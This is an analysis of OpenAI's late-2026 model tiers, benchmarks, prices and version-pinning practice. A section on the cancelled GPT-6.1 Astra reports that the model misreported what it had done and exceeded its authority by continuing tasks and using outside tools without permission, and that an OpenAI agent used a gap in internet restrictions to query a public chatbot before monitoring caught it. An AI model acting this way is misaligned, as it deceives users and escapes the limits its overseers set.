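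GPT-6.1 Sol scored 12 points higher than GPT-6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, and 8 points higher for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge. It gained only 4 or 5 points on the two tests of office work.

GPT-6.1 Sol also appears to have reversed some of GPT-6 Sol's losses to GPT-5.6 Sol. Wheatley (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price* that it matched Astra on DeepSWE, a test of long programming jobs, at roughly a fifth of the cost. Astra's published score was 74.1%, so GPT-6.1 Sol scored about 5 points higher than GPT-6 Sol and passed GPT-5.6 Sol's 72.7%. The benchmarks gave weak support on 22 September to OpenAI's statement that the new Sol outperforms the old flagship, but the statement was much easier to defend a week later.

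Wheatley reports that GPT-6.1 Sol outscored Anthropic's current model, Opus 5.5, on AutomationBench, the test of business workflows, for about a third of the cost. Opus 5.5 leads by six points on the index, however. A company automating routine work across business software has reason to give more weight to the AutomationBench result.

Anthropic had also released a new model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. On 28 September, Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 56, four points above GPT-6.1 Sol. It also found that Sonnet 5.5 used more output tokens per task than any other model it had measured. GPT-6 Sol had matched Sonnet 5 on price, but the two were their companies' newest mid-priced models for only six days.

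Wheatley complains that the release makes OpenAI's names harder to follow, because GPT-6.1 Sol was weaker than GPT-6 Astra despite its higher number. It scored one point lower on the index. Buyers can compare version numbers within a tier but not across tiers.

Astra's one-point lead came at $3.26 per task, four and a half times the cost of GPT-6.1 Sol. On the Coding Agent Index, GPT-6.1 Sol at xhigh effort beat Astra by a point for less than 15% of the cost. After 29 September, developers needed a specific reason to pay for Astra, although Schenck (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*, still describes it as the more capable model.

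OpenAI gave no public reason for replacing GPT-6 Sol so soon. GPT-6.1 Sol must have been close to finished when GPT-6 Sol came out, so OpenAI could have waited a week and released only the better model. But then OpenAI would have had no answer to Opus 5.5 for that week, and customers would have kept paying twice as much for Sol, either of which could have been reason enough not to wait.

### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

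OpenAI had also planned to upgrade its flagship with GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September, the day before GPT-6.1 Sol appeared, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped the upgrade over safety problems found in internal tests. *OpenAI因安全担忧取消发布下一代新模型GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026), a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives October as the planned release date. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

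Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, told the newspaper that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than the previous model in two ways. It was more deceptive, because it didn't always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It also exceeded its authority more often, sometimes continuing a task without asking the user's permission and using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

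Jain described a trade-off between these faults and laziness, OpenAI's term for giving up at the first obstacle. A model trained to push past obstacles may also push past some it should respect. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessor, but OpenAI judged that it didn't meet the company's standard for safety and alignment.

Press headlines were blunter. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays the *Journal*'s report, and *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites the *New York Times*.

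In the week before the cancellation, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to send a query to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the incident within 15 minutes, and the company paused training of its most capable models. Training was still paused when the *Journal* published its report.

Jain's criticisms, as 凤凰网 reports them, concern only GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.1 Sol has the same generation number, and OpenAI released it a day later, so customers could reasonably ask how much training the two models shared. The main consequence for OpenAI's range was that GPT-6 Astra remained the flagship until mid-November, while the tier below it moved to GPT-6.1.

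### October and November

Although GPT-6.1 Sol had replaced GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI used updated versions of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna for the October rollout to ChatGPT's Chat mode. Many paying subscribers therefore first used GPT-6 Sol after OpenAI had offered developers a better model.

Willison wrote on 22 September that GPT-6 Sol left no reason to use GPT-5.6 Terra. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October at half of Sol's prices, which gave users a reason to choose the Terra tier again.

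On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Sol's prices didn't change, but Astra's fell by 20%, to $8 and $40. Astra's cached input price fell from $1 to 40 cents, giving it the same 95% discount as Sol. The agent job costs $4.32 on GPT-6.2 Astra, down from $6.30 and less than the $4.95 it would have cost on Fable 5.1 in September.

Artificial Analysis scored GPT-6.2 Astra five points above GPT-6 Astra on the new version of its index, behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57, two points above GPT-6.1 Sol and two below Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Sol had trailed Opus 5.5 by ten points in September. The two versions of the index contain different tests, so the eight-point narrowing is approximate, but OpenAI had clearly closed most of the gap within two months without raising Sol's price.

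GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on the Coding Agent Index, mainly because its score on one component, SWE-Atlas-QnA, fell by 14 points. Its answers on that component were more likely to leave out key facts.

Luna also gained a new competitor. Artificial Analysis reported on 9 November that Meta's Muse Ember matched Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 at a third of the cost per task.

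### OpenAI's range in December 2026

The table shows the newest model in each tier, with prices in dollars per million tokens.

| Tier | Newest model | Released | Input | Cached input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
| Sol | GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| Terra | GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October | $1.00 | – | $5.00 |
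| Luna | GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

Luna is the only tier in which the September model still appears to be the newest. Sol costs 20 times as much as Luna for ordinary input and output, but 10 times as much for cached input, because OpenAI halved Sol's cached-input rate. The agent job now costs 17 times as much on Sol as on Luna, down from 20.

GPT-6 Sol probably still works in the API, although its status in December is unclear. Artificial Analysis was describing the range OpenAI promotes when it wrote that GPT-6.1 Sol "replaces" GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI usually keeps older models available for months. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra stayed on sale after GPT-6 arrived, and Franzen's September price comparison still includes GPT-5.4. A developer can check by sending a request to `gpt-6-sol`.

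There is little reason to choose GPT-6 Sol for a new project. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol cost the same for input and output, but half as much for cached input, and both score higher on the general index.

### Testing and pinning a version

Pinning means naming an exact model version in every request, so that an application's behaviour doesn't change when a newer model appears. Developers usually test a version on their own tasks before pinning it. A company that began a two-week trial of GPT-6 Sol on 22 September would have finished it a week after the model was replaced.

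GPT-6 Sol was the newest Sol for seven days, which was unusually short. GPT-5.6 Sol was the newest for 75 days after general release, and GPT-6.1 Sol for 49. Even at those longer intervals, a company that takes a month to approve each model would spend much of its time running one that OpenAI had already improved on.

Skipping a version can save money. Suppose testing and approving a new Sol takes $5,000 of staff time, and GPT-6.1 Sol would cut a company's bill by the 31% that Artificial Analysis measured. Over the 49 days before GPT-6.2 Sol arrived, the switch would have paid for itself only if the company was spending more than about $10,000 a month on GPT-6 Sol. A smaller customer would have done better to wait and test once, unless it needed the extra accuracy, though nobody knew in September that the wait would be 49 days.

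Moving to each new version without testing is also risky, because a new version can be worse at some tasks. GPT-6 Sol scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on long programming jobs, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on the coding index, even though the general index rose both times. A team whose product answers questions about a codebase might have noticed the November drop only through complaints. Developers who use a cascade also have to recheck the rule for accepting a cheap model's answers, because a new version makes different mistakes.

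Developers can manage frequent model releases by keeping tests cheap enough to repeat for each one. A fixed set of 200 real tasks would cost about $210 to run on GPT-6 Sol, at the $1.05 per task measured on the index, and about $144 on GPT-6.1 Sol. If software can mark most of the results, a developer can test each new Sol within a day, keep the old version pinned until the new one passes, and switch back if problems appear. The old version is a safe fallback only while OpenAI continues to run it.
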